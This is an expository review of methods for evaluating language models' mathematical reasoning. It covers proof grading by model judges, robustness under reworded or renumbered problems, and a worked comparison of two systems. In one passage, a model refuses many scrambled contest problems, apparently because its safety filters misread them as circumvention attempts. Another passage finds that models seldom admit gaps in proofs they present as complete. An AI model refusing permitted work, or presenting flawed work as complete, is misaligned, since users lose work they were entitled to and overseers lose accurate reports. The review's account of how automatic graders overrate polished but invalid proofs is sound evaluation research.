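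Scores on ProofGrid also suggest that the gap between answers and proofs can close for a strong model. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare three models on MATH-500, which tests final answers, and on writing proofs in simple logic. GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% on answers and 35% on proofs, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% and 49%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% and 94%. The two tests again use different problems, so the comparison is rough. On another proof-writing task, o3 scored only 22%, and no model had solved the hardest tasks.

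Later models have done well on university mathematics. Experts in Gonzalez and colleagues' study passed 86.4% of the proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro and 76.8% of those by GPT-5 Pro. Pass rates differed widely between fields, however. The experts passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs in differential equations, where a proof often follows a standard method, but only 27.3% in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new. A test of reasoning validity therefore needs problems from the field where the model will be used.

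### Why graders miss errors

Models' proofs seldom include any mention of their own gaps. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 that included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. All but five of these came from o3. The grader usually has to find the error unaided in a text that looks complete.

Ma and colleagues studied the errors an automatic grader makes when scoring proofs. Their ProofGrader uses o3 with a reference solution and a marking scheme to grade each proof five times, then takes the median. On 435 proofs, its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It scored 10.8% of the proofs at least two points too high and 12.2% at least two points too low, so it wasn't lenient overall.

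The researchers then read 50 proofs that ProofGrader had badly misgraded. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer to the fifth problem of the 2023 Asian Pacific Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini based an elaborate argument on a *height function*, which assigns numbers to the objects in a problem to put them in order. It never checked that this ordering was consistent or that the paths in its construction didn't cross, though the proof needed both conditions. ProofGrader still gave the proof too much credit. Ma and colleagues say ProofGrader tends to reward a proof's overall structure and technical vocabulary without checking the conditions the proof depends on.

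That explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading cases, not from a controlled experiment. To confirm it, someone would have to rewrite the height-function proof in plain words without adding the missing checks, then see whether the score fell.

Other proofs gained points because their sections and lemmas matched the marking scheme, even though the central claim was false. ProofGrader also tended to treat a fatal error as a missing justification. In one case, a proof by DeepSeek R1 depended entirely on the assertion that a certain expression is never negative, which simple counterexamples disprove.

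ProofGrader deducted too many marks for different reasons. In another solution, R1 started with wrong equations, abandoned them and then gave a valid argument. A human grader marks the final argument, but ProofGrader also deducted marks for the abandoned equations. In a geometry proof by o3, ProofGrader treated everything after a single mislabelled point as invalid.

A grader's errors can distort a comparison between models even if they cancel out on average. If one model writes grand but incomplete arguments and another often starts again after a mistake, ProofGrader would score the first higher even if both deserved the same average.

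Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether newer model judges agree with experts. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs in their fields. A proof passed if it earned at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows for minor gaps in exposition. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the seven model judges with the experts. The false negative rates of Llama and GPT-5.2 Pro are calculated from the other figures.

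| Judge | Proofs passed | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancel. It wrongly rejected about 8% of all the proofs and wrongly accepted about 13%. GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest judge overall, but the experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

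DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were too strict in complex analysis. They gave lower scores than the experts did, because the experts accepted routine steps that a proof left implicit. In combinatorics, Llama and Qwen 2.5 Max gave scores about 0.3 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Their grading correlated only weakly with dense mathematical typesetting (0.16 and 0.17), so formatting can explain only a small part of their leniency. GPT-5.2 Pro's grading showed no such correlation.

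Judges did better in the Open Proof Corpus. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3% of 292 proofs, close to the 90.4% agreement between two people. About 64% of these proofs were incorrect. Even if all of GPT-5's errors were false positives, it accepted only 17% of the incorrect proofs, less than half of GPT-5.2 Pro's rate in QEDBench. QEDBench has more advanced problems and counts nearly complete proofs as failures. A judge's false positive rate therefore has to be measured on proofs like the ones it will grade.

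Models may also judge their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. In Dekoninck and colleagues' test, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of those by three other models. ProofGrader, which is based on o3, also made the most errors on o3's proofs. However, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no sign that judges favoured their own model family after controlling for proof quality. The evidence is mixed, but using a judge from another developer is an easy precaution.

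A model's ability to solve a problem affects how it grades. Ma and colleagues found that o3 overgraded proofs by 1.4 points on average for olympiad problems it could barely solve, when it had no reference solution or marking scheme. It couldn't judge how much progress an incomplete argument had made.

Easy problems pose a different risk, because the judge can work out the answer and look for it in the solution. Sun and colleagues had judges grade solutions with right answers but corrupted steps, then used a model to classify the judges' written reasoning. The judges often solved the problem first, then either missed the flaw or noticed something odd and invented a justification for it. The classification is rough, since it matched the researchers' own in only 74 of 100 sampled cases.

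The researchers looked for the same bias inside the judges by training *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on four models with public weights. The probes found some representation of whether reasoning was valid, but they didn't reliably classify the spoiled solutions as invalid when the answer was right. This suggests that the right answer affects how a model represents the solution as well as the grade it gives. A probe can miss information stored in another form, so the result doesn't prove that the models failed to represent the flaw.

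Sun and colleagues gave the same kind of test to 195 US adults, who solved 80.8% of school-level word problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the spoiled solutions. The participants spent less time grading than solving. The nine frontier models each solved at least 94.7% of their problems, but the best grader, Claude Fable 5, correctly graded only 83.4% of the spoiled solutions. People had easier problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models', but their accuracy dropped much less from solving to grading than that of most models.

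### Hiding the final answer

If a right answer distracts the judge from the steps, the obvious remedy is to remove it. The best evidence for this comes from models with public weights. Sun and colleagues replaced a model's internal activations for a right final answer with those for a wrong one, and its verdicts flipped at substantial rates. This doesn't show that hiding the answer would work, because a judge that sees a wrong answer can reject the solution without reading the steps. A direct test would remove the answer from both sound and spoiled solutions and measure how many of each the judge accepts.

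Hiding the final answer would probably bring only a partial improvement. A judge that can solve the problem can still derive the answer, and it may search for steps that seem to lead there. The answer also tends to appear before the last line. In the student's solution, deleting "The answer is 8" would leave the 8 in step 3. Many other problems have no answer to hide because they ask for a proof of a given statement, and the judges in QEDBench passed many flawed proofs on such problems.

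Showing the judge one inference at a time would hide more of the proof. For step 2, the judge would see only the values for k = 1, 2 and 3 and the conclusion that k(k + 1) is always even. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs containing inferences that the same models reject when shown them alone. Even the strongest models were inconsistent in this way. Their result comes from formal logic, where each inference is easy to isolate. In ordinary prose, someone first has to decide which earlier statements a step relies on. A judge who sees only one step also can't tell whether the whole proof reaches its intended conclusion.

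### Supplying a reference solution

Three studies tested whether giving the judge a reference solution helps, and the results depend on what the judge has to decide. Dekoninck and colleagues asked eight judges for a verdict of correct or incorrect. Adding the official solution changed their accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%.

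The other two studies used the 0–7 scale. The table gives the average difference between the judge's score and the human score. Ma and colleagues used o3 as the judge, while Mahdavi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro on two collections of proofs.

| What the judge had besides the proof | Ma and colleagues | Mahdavi, 2025 olympiads | Mahdavi, IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 1.68 | 2.32 | 1.76 |
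| Reference solution | 1.33 | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Reference solution and marking scheme | 0.96 | 1.49 | 1.26 |

The reference solution alone helped a little, and the marking scheme helped more. The figures in the top row are poor, since a grader who gave every proof the average score would have been off by only 1.87 points on Mahdavi and colleagues' collection from the 2025 olympiads. Gemini mainly erred by giving weak proofs too much credit, and it almost never scored one below 3. It could already tell complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well, which may explain why reference solutions made so little difference to the verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus.

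Part of the benefit in Ma and colleagues' study arose because the judge used the same marking schemes as the human experts. Sharing a scheme would bring their grades closer even if it divided the points arbitrarily. When the researchers gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model had written them. More than half of the improvement over a reference solution alone therefore came from sharing the experts' scheme. Mahdavi and colleagues' results don't have this problem, because their judge derived its own scheme from reference solutions.

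In this method, the model groups the known solutions by approach, finds the group closest to the proof, breaks that group's solution into its main ideas, divides 7 points among them and then grades the proof. Giving more points to the ideas that are hardest to find reduced the average error further, to 1.33 and 1.19. Grading several times and averaging the scores didn't consistently improve most versions of the method, so the improvement didn't come merely from using more computation.

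Gonzalez and colleagues are more pessimistic about rubrics. They conclude that detailed instructions hardly change how a model judges, because GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the human experts' at 0.69 when it used the expert rubric and 0.67 when it used the stricter course rubric. But the experts had graded only by the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course rubric should have agreed with them less. The small change suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro didn't fully apply the stricter rules. It doesn't show that rubrics are useless, since both conditions included one.

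Automatic graders can be much more reliable for average scores than for individual proofs, as results from IMO-Bench illustrate. Luong and colleagues gave their proof grader a reference solution and grading guidelines, and its average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. In a separate test, models sorted individual proofs into four categories without a reference solution, and the best model got 54.0% right. Luong and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing material and to averaging, which smooths out errors on individual proofs. By comparison, their grader for short answers agreed with people on 791 of 800 solutions.

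Better grading helps when a model writes several proofs and a judge has to choose one. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025. The proofs that ProofGrader scored highest received an average of 4.14 out of 7 from experts. Those chosen by a judge that only labeled each proof correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, while the best proof for each problem averaged 4.62.

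A reference solution can expose an error that the judge would otherwise miss. o3 gave full marks, 7 points, to its own proof for a 2022 problem from the Putnam, an American university competition, when it graded the proof with no other material. With a reference solution and marking scheme, it gave 1 point, because the proof uses an inequality that fails for numbers larger than 1 in absolute value. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs with the largest differences of this kind and found that 16 combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error.

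But ProofGrader also had a reference solution and a marking scheme when it overrated the height-function proof. Neither was enough to check whether a proof by a different method had met its own conditions. A marking scheme can even make grading less accurate if a flawed proof copies the scheme's structure.

Models can still help people find errors in proofs that nobody has formalised. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini wrote a summary of each proof that listed possible gaps, but it was told not to give a verdict. The human judges said the summaries made them faster and more accurate. Their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts didn't change significantly after they started using the summaries, so there was no sign that the summaries had swayed them towards its opinions.

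## Measuring robustness on new and altered problems

A valid proof shows that a model solved one problem on one occasion. To measure robustness, an evaluator needs other problems, such as 12/24 for the digit rule, or the same problem in another form.

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school word problems. In one of them, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. The answer is 72. A model may get this right for reasons that won't help it answer other questions, and four tests can detect such reasons.

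| Test | Example | Right answer | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh problem | A new word problem, written after the model's training | Depends on the problem | Memorisation |
| Rewording | "Natalia's April sales were 48 clips. In May she sold half that number." | 72 | Sensitivity to wording |
| Change of answer | 30 friends in April, a fifth as many clips in May | 36 | Copying a familiar pattern |
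| Repeated runs | The original question, ten times | 72 | Luck |

One test can't replace another. A model that has memorised the number 72 may pass the rewording and all ten repeated runs, where the right answer stays the same, but it will fail when the numbers change. An answer of 72 then suggests that the model recalled the original result, while 45 (30 + 15) suggests that it kept "half" from the original version.

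### The size of a drop

Let C be a model's score on the original ("clean") problems and P its score on the altered ("perturbed") ones. Then

$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{100\,(C-P)}{C},\text{ in per cent}.$$

Suppose that a change lowers model A's score from 90 to 81 and model B's from 80 to 78.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 81 | 9 | 10% |
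| B | 80 | 78 | 2 | 2.5% |

B's score drops less in relative terms, but A still solves more of the altered problems, so a customer who saw only the relative drops would wrongly choose B.

The same thing happens with real agents. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools. It then altered one of four sources of information at a time: the user's request, the written procedure, the record of earlier work or the description of a tool. Each alteration removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, so every task had 12 altered versions. The table shows results for five of the models on APEX-Agents.

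| Model | Original | Altered | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |

Of the ten models, Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative drop and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the largest, but Flash still scored 8 points higher than Kimi-K3 on the altered tasks. Hunyuan and Qwen scored the same on the original tasks, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much on the altered ones. Robustness in one setting is also a poor predictor of robustness in another, since Kimi-K3 lost 28.1% on Toolathlon.

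With only 25 tasks, a score of 64 has a standard error of almost 10 points, so Hunyuan and Qwen may not be equally good at the original tasks. A lucky original score also inflates the drop that follows. Luck alone is unlikely to explain Flash's loss of 41 points, but it could explain many of the smaller differences.

### Success over repeated runs

A model's answers vary from run to run because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Suppose a model solves a problem in 3 of 10 runs, and an evaluator draws two of those runs at random. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs, of which 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 contain two failures and 3 × 2 / 2 = 3 contain two successes. The chance that at least one of the two runs succeeds is (45 − 21)/45, or 53%, and the chance that both do is 3/45, or 7%.

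For c successes in n runs and a draw of k runs, the same counting gives

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad P(\text{all})=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where the bracket with n over k is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Squaring the observed rate of 0.3 would give 9% for two successes. That method overestimates on average, because it treats a single lucky run as if it could happen twice. Counting pairs of different runs avoids this.

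The two measures suit different uses. A programmer with good tests can run a model twice and keep whichever program passes, so one success is enough. Someone who lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs it to succeed every time. Two models with the same average success rate can differ on both measures.

| Model | Average success | At least one of two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem in 3 of 10 runs | 30% | 53% | 7% |
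| Always solves 30% of the problems, never the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Running a model repeatedly won't reveal an error that it makes every time. In *Wrong and More Confident*, the experiment with economics exam questions, each model answered every version of a question five times, with the randomness setting at zero. Its final answer still changed about 0.6 to 0.7 times on average over the five runs. The misleading passage made models without a reasoning mode slightly more consistent, because they tended to repeat one wrong answer.

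### GSM-Symbolic and its re-analysis

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and made 50 variants of each. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants than on the originals, and they took this as a sign that language models are limited in logical reasoning. They also added clauses to questions that seemed relevant but weren't. Golsefid (2026) reports in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* that a single such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

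Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of the variants, without the added clauses, on 20 of the models. A model that struggles with one variant of a question will probably struggle with the others, so 50 variants don't count as 50 independent questions. Their statistical model therefore gives each question its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still have got worse by a few points, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop reliably.

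The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed otherwise. Długosz and colleagues measured the digits in each question by adding up the logarithms of its whole numbers:

$$\gamma=\log_{10}n_1+\log_{10}n_2+\dots$$

A question whose only number is 48 scores 1.7, and one whose only number is 4,800 scores 3.7. Adjusting for this measure left only about half of the eight significant changes still significant. The models whose changes lost significance may have understood the variants but got the arithmetic wrong.

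Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models four other prompts. Two reworded and reformatted the worked examples, and two had the model write a Python function so that a computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of these prompts, so the original result depended partly on the prompt. The re-analysis leaves out OpenAI's models and covers nothing newer than 2024, which makes it more useful as a lesson in method than as evidence about current models.

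### Changing the numbers

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, tried to change numbers without making the arithmetic harder, using a method called *numeric remapping*. A model first writes each question as a formula. For Natalia's clips, the formula is 48 + 48/2, and a program checks that it gives the published answer, 72. The model then proposes new values, such as 30 for the first month and 5 for the divisor, and the program calculates the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36. Finally, the model lists the phrases to replace, and the program replaces them.

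Replacing the phrases requires care. "Half as many" has to become "a fifth as many". If the new question instead said that Natalia sold 5 clips in May, the right answer would be 35, and the test would mark that answer wrong. Barker and colleagues discarded every question that failed their checks, which left 732 of 1,885 GSM8K questions. They kept over 90% of the questions from MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of simpler word problems.

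| Model | GSM8K | MAWPS | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

Barker and colleagues measure each model's drop from 100%, so on GSM8K they report a drop of 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma. But they selected questions that GPT-OSS had answered correctly, and the other two models had missed some of these in their original form. Gemma solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original questions, so it solved at most 1,627 of the 1,885 selected ones, or 86%. If the final 732 questions were typical of those 1,885, Gemma dropped at most 12 points and DeepSeek-R1, by the same calculation, at most 7.

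Even the figure for GPT-OSS may be partly due to chance. It answered 94% of the original questions correctly in one run. If it had a 94% chance on every question, it would fail 6% of the selected questions when asked again with the same numbers. The real effect is probably smaller, because most questions are reliably easy or hard for a given model, but measuring it would require a second run of the original questions. Some altered questions may also be faulty, like the benchmark items whose flaws cause right answers to be marked wrong. The near-perfect results on MAWPS and MultiArith show that these models can apply a simple method to new numbers. The failures on GSM8K have more to do with its longer and more varied questions.

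### Scrambled text and ordinary typos

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 fixed rules to alter the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a contest for American high-school students, while keeping the numbers and answers. One rule inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, another reverses the word order, a third mixes in the words of a second problem, and others write the text into a grid along a winding path. The prompt explains the rule where necessary, and the model has to restore the problem before solving it.

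The strongest models lost little accuracy, an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the models with public weights lost up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around them.

A model that refuses a problem has failed to solve it, but the refusal isn't evidence of bad reasoning. Suppose a model solves 90% of the original problems, refuses half of the altered ones and solves 90% of the rest. Its score falls to 45%, a relative drop of 50%, although it reasons as well as before whenever it answers. An evaluator should report the refusal rate next to the success rate. The success rate among answered problems is also useful, but it can overstate the model's ability if the model refuses the hardest ones.

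The scrambled problems test reading as well as mathematics. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text wound through the grid horizontally and 65% when it wound vertically. The mathematics was the same, so the extra failures must have come from unscrambling the text. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached the 32,000-token limit, and a model could use many of those tokens to unscramble the text. These scores therefore don't fully support their conclusion that the weaker models' *reasoning* is fragile.

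A second experiment supports this better because it does not change the problems' wording. Golikov and colleagues put several problems into one prompt and graded only the last. Every model with public weights did worse on that problem than when it was the only one in the prompt.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks, paraphrases and other changes that are more common in practice than writing a question in a winding grid. The table shows results for four of its eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the loss in percentage points from the *worst* change of its kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

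| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Padding with symbols or spaces | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest loss, about 21%, occurred in a small model under one kind of change. Typos, however, caused about as large a loss in the commercial models as in the others. Taking the worst of several results exaggerates all these losses, for the same reason that publishing the best of 27 private versions inflates a model's Arena score.

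Romanou and colleagues also ranked six models with public weights before and after each change, and the order differed in 63% of cases. Swapping two neighbouring models would count as a different order but leave a rank correlation of 0.94. Typical correlations were lower, ranging from 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks and newlines when the prompt contained no worked examples. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because each model answered each version only once.

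The two benchmarks suggest different conclusions partly because they test models under different conditions. Golikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, while Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its lowest and asked for the letter of the answer. More reasoning may not remove the problem, though. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, three kinds of damage to words still lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without step-by-step reasoning.

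### Variation within and between problems

An average can stay the same while individual answers change, because a rewording may help on one problem and hurt on another. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of right and wrong answers into two parts. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of versions of problem i that a model answers correctly. Then

$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between problems}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}_{\text{within problems}}.$$

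Their *brittleness score* is the share of the total variation in results that occurs between versions of the same problem. A model with 50% accuracy scores 0 if it solves half of the problems in every version and the rest in none, and 1 if it solves each problem in half of its versions.

In most of the models with public weights, about half of the variance lay within problems, compared with over 25% in the commercial models. Each version was run only once, so these figures include chance as well as sensitivity to wording, and Romanou and colleagues treat them as upper limits. A highly accurate model can also have a high brittleness score. For example, a model that fails one in 50 versions of every problem has an accuracy of 98%, but its brittleness score is 1 because all of its variance lies within problems.

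### An irrelevant detail in an economics problem

The misleading passages in *Wrong and More Confident* also leave the right answer unchanged, but they affect which information the model treats as relevant. They lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average (13 on questions that asked for an explanation), and 37 of the 38 models did worse with them. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, but it was only about as accurate as the average model.

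The study's single author, Piyush Akimitsu, concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. He divided the models by whether they reason before answering.

| Type of model | Without the passage | With the passage | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

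Measured in points, the losses are similar, and the differences aren't statistically significant. But models without a reasoning mode lost almost a third of their correct answers, while those that reason by default lost about a sixth. These relative drops, calculated here from Akimitsu's figures, suggest that reasoning helps. The last row has only five models, however, so neither measure settles the question. Akimitsu describes his result as a failure to find a difference, not as evidence that the types are alike.

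The design makes several other explanations for the drop less likely. Each problem appears both with and without the passage, so differences in difficulty between problems can't explain it. The problems are private, and the five runs reduce the effect of luck. Grading errors are an unlikely cause because the drop was larger on answers graded by a fixed rule (21 points) than on those graded by a model (10 points). The design can't show whether the passage lowered scores because it was misleading or because it made the question longer. Adding a second control, with an obviously irrelevant passage of equal length, would separate these two effects.

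### Fresh problems and contamination

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. Evaluators can avoid it by writing problems after the training data were collected, or by keeping problems private. Golsefid cites 2024 re-tests, with controls for contamination, in which part of the drop on altered school problems was attributed to memorisation. The nearly identical public and private results on AA-Omniscience suggest that contamination doesn't always raise scores noticeably.

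Rewording problems can't rule out memorisation. The AIME problems were public, so a model that recognised one after unscrambling it could have recalled the answer, and this might explain some of the frontier models' resilience. Changing the numbers is a better test, but a model may also have memorised the method from many similar problems, which only a new kind of problem would reveal.

New problems may be harder than the old ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on a public set and 80% on a new one. An older model, trained before either set existed, can serve as a control. If it scores 70% and 68%, the new set is about 2 points harder, and the other 8 points may be due to memorisation. This assumes that the same things are difficult for both models, so it is safer to use several older models. The evaluator can also have people solve both sets.

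### Unanswerable questions and human solvers

An alteration can make a question ambiguous. If Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April "and half in May", she may have sold 24 in May, for a total of 72, or half of her total in May, for a total of 96. An answer of 96 follows from the second reading and involves no error in reasoning.

Other changes make a question unanswerable. Golsefid deliberately made such versions of the 100 questions behind *GSM-Symbolic* and gave credit for refusing or pointing out the problem. The four models she tested, all from 2025 or earlier, usually noticed when information was missing or evidence was invented. But they did poorly on impossible premises, often calculating an answer as if nothing were wrong. An evaluator who expected a number would have credited those answers and penalized responses that refused or pointed out the problem.

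An agent may be able to recover a missing fact. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, an agent must value an acquisition from notes that lack a necessary figure. The right answer remains $5,871.6 million, and a simulated user supplies the figure if the agent asks. An agent may fail this task because it didn't ask, which is a serious fault in an assistant but a different one from bad arithmetic. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request hurt performance far more than any other change.

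To find out how much of a drop in accuracy is specific to the model, an evaluator needs to retest the model on the original problems and test people on both versions. Suppose a model solved every problem in a set once and now solves 80% of the altered versions. It solves 92% of the originals on a second run, so luck accounts for 8 of the 20 points. People solve 92% of the originals and 86% of the altered versions, so the changes made the problems about 6 points harder for people too. The remaining 6 points seem specific to the model.

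Checking that an alteration preserves a question's meaning doesn't replace testing the altered question on people. Romanou and colleagues had a model judge and three experts check samples of their altered questions, and 99.8% kept all the crucial information. But a question can keep its information and still become harder to read. Golikov and colleagues call their scrambled problems trivial for a person with pen, paper and the decoding rules. That is plausible for reversed words, but less obviously true for two problems interleaved letter by letter.

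The people also have to be able to solve the originals. Someone who can't solve an AIME problem in plain English will do no worse when it is scrambled, so their results would make the scrambling look harmless. In about a fifth of the model-problem pairs in Akimitsu's data, the model likewise failed all ten attempts at the version without the passage, so adding the passage could not lower its score. Excluding these pairs raised the average loss from 12.6 to 17.1 points.

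## Running a comparison that keeps the properties apart

Suppose a company answers customers' questions about household finance, such as what the monthly payment on a loan will be. It uses system A, which writes short, plain answers, and is considering system B, which writes longer, more technical ones with headings and tables. The systems and their results are invented to show how to measure all four properties, and customers' preferences, in one comparison.

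### Deciding what "better" means

The company first writes down what would count as better, because a team that has already seen the results can usually find some measure on which its favourite wins. It names one main measure, problem-solving success, and the smallest difference that matters. It will switch to B only if the data rule out a fall of more than three points in problem-solving success. It will also report the other properties, but they cannot reverse the decision.

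Next, the company tries out the procedure on questions that won't be in the test, since a pilot can expose faults such as the awkward Hindi templates in Datta and Baitalik's study. It then finalizes the test of 200 questions, each with a verified result, a rubric for the reasoning and an altered version with new numbers. From then on, nobody changes a question, an answer key or a rule for excluding answers, and neither system's developers see the test.

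In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied what information a model judge needs. They wrote down 83 predictions with numerical pass marks before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction but only 32 met the pass mark. Without the pass marks, they could have presented all 50 as successes. But they kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot verify the dates.

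### Collecting and rewriting the answers

Both systems get the same questions, tools and time limits. Refusals and blank answers count as failures. In this example each system answers each question once, so some of the differences will be due to chance, and repeated runs would show how much.

A third model, from another developer, then rewrites every answer in plain prose. It is told to keep every claim, number, step and expression of doubt, including the mistakes. People who don't know which system wrote the answers compare the original and rewritten versions of a random sample.

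The company also plants known errors in a few answers before they are rewritten. If the rewriter corrects 3 of 40 planted errors, it probably corrects some real ones too, which helps whichever system makes more errors. When a rewrite changes the meaning, the company has it redone rather than dropping the question, because the answers that are hardest to rewrite may also be the worst.

### Labelling each property separately

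Using the methods already described, the graders check the original answers' results against an answer key and their claims against evidence. They check the steps in the rewritten answers against a rubric and use the altered questions to test robustness.

The grader who checks the steps doesn't know whether the result matched the answer key, and no grader knows which system wrote an answer or which one customers preferred. One person scoring every property at once might let a single impression affect all the scores. A second grader labels a random sample of the answers to show how much the labels depend on who assigns them.

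Customers see the two systems' answers to each question in random order and choose between them. One group sees the original versions and another sees the rewritten ones.

### The joint table

Customers prefer B in 63% of the original pairs. The first table sorts their choices by which system solved the problem.

| Which system solved it | Questions | B preferred, original style | B preferred, common style |
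|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 122 | 81 | 61 |
| Only A | 24 | 9 | 3 |
| Only B | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 48 | 31 | 25 |
| All | 200 | 126 (63%) | 94 (47%) |

In the original style, B wins by 126 votes to 74. Its whole lead comes from the 170 questions where both systems succeed or both fail, which it wins by 112 to 58. In the common style, B's share of the votes on these questions falls from 66% to 51%. In this comparison, presentation therefore mostly affects choices between answers that both succeed or both fail, but it also leads customers to choose some wrong answers over right ones. They chose B's wrong answer over A's right one on 9 questions in the original style and on 3 in the common style.

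The second table shows the properties side by side. "Only A" counts the questions that system A passed and system B did not, and "only B" counts the reverse. In the first two rows, they instead count the questions on which customers preferred A or B, respectively.

| Measure | A | B | Only A | Only B | B minus A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, original style | 37% | 63% | 74 | 126 | +26 ± 13 |
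| Preferred, common style | 53% | 47% | 106 | 94 | −6 ± 14 |
| Problem solved | 73% | 64% | 24 | 6 | −9 ± 5 |
| All steps valid | 65% | 53% | 36 | 12 | −12 ± 7 |
| Solved, with all steps valid | 62% | 49% | 34 | 8 | −13 ± 6 |
| Altered version solved | 69% | 52% | 46 | 12 | −17 ± 7 |
| Claims that are true | 95% | 94% | – | – | −1 ± 2 |
| Clear to readers (122 questions) | 71% | 88% | 7 | 27 | +16 ± 9 |

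B is clearer and more popular, but the company keeps A because B solves fewer problems and drops 12 points when the numbers are changed, compared with 4 for A. Checking only the facts would not have revealed this, since the share of true claims hardly differs.

### The paired interval

Because both systems answered the same questions, the company can ignore the 170 on which they had the same result. If B loses l questions that A solved and gains g that A missed, out of n, then

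$$\text{change}=\frac{g-l}{n},\qquad \text{margin}=\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}.$$

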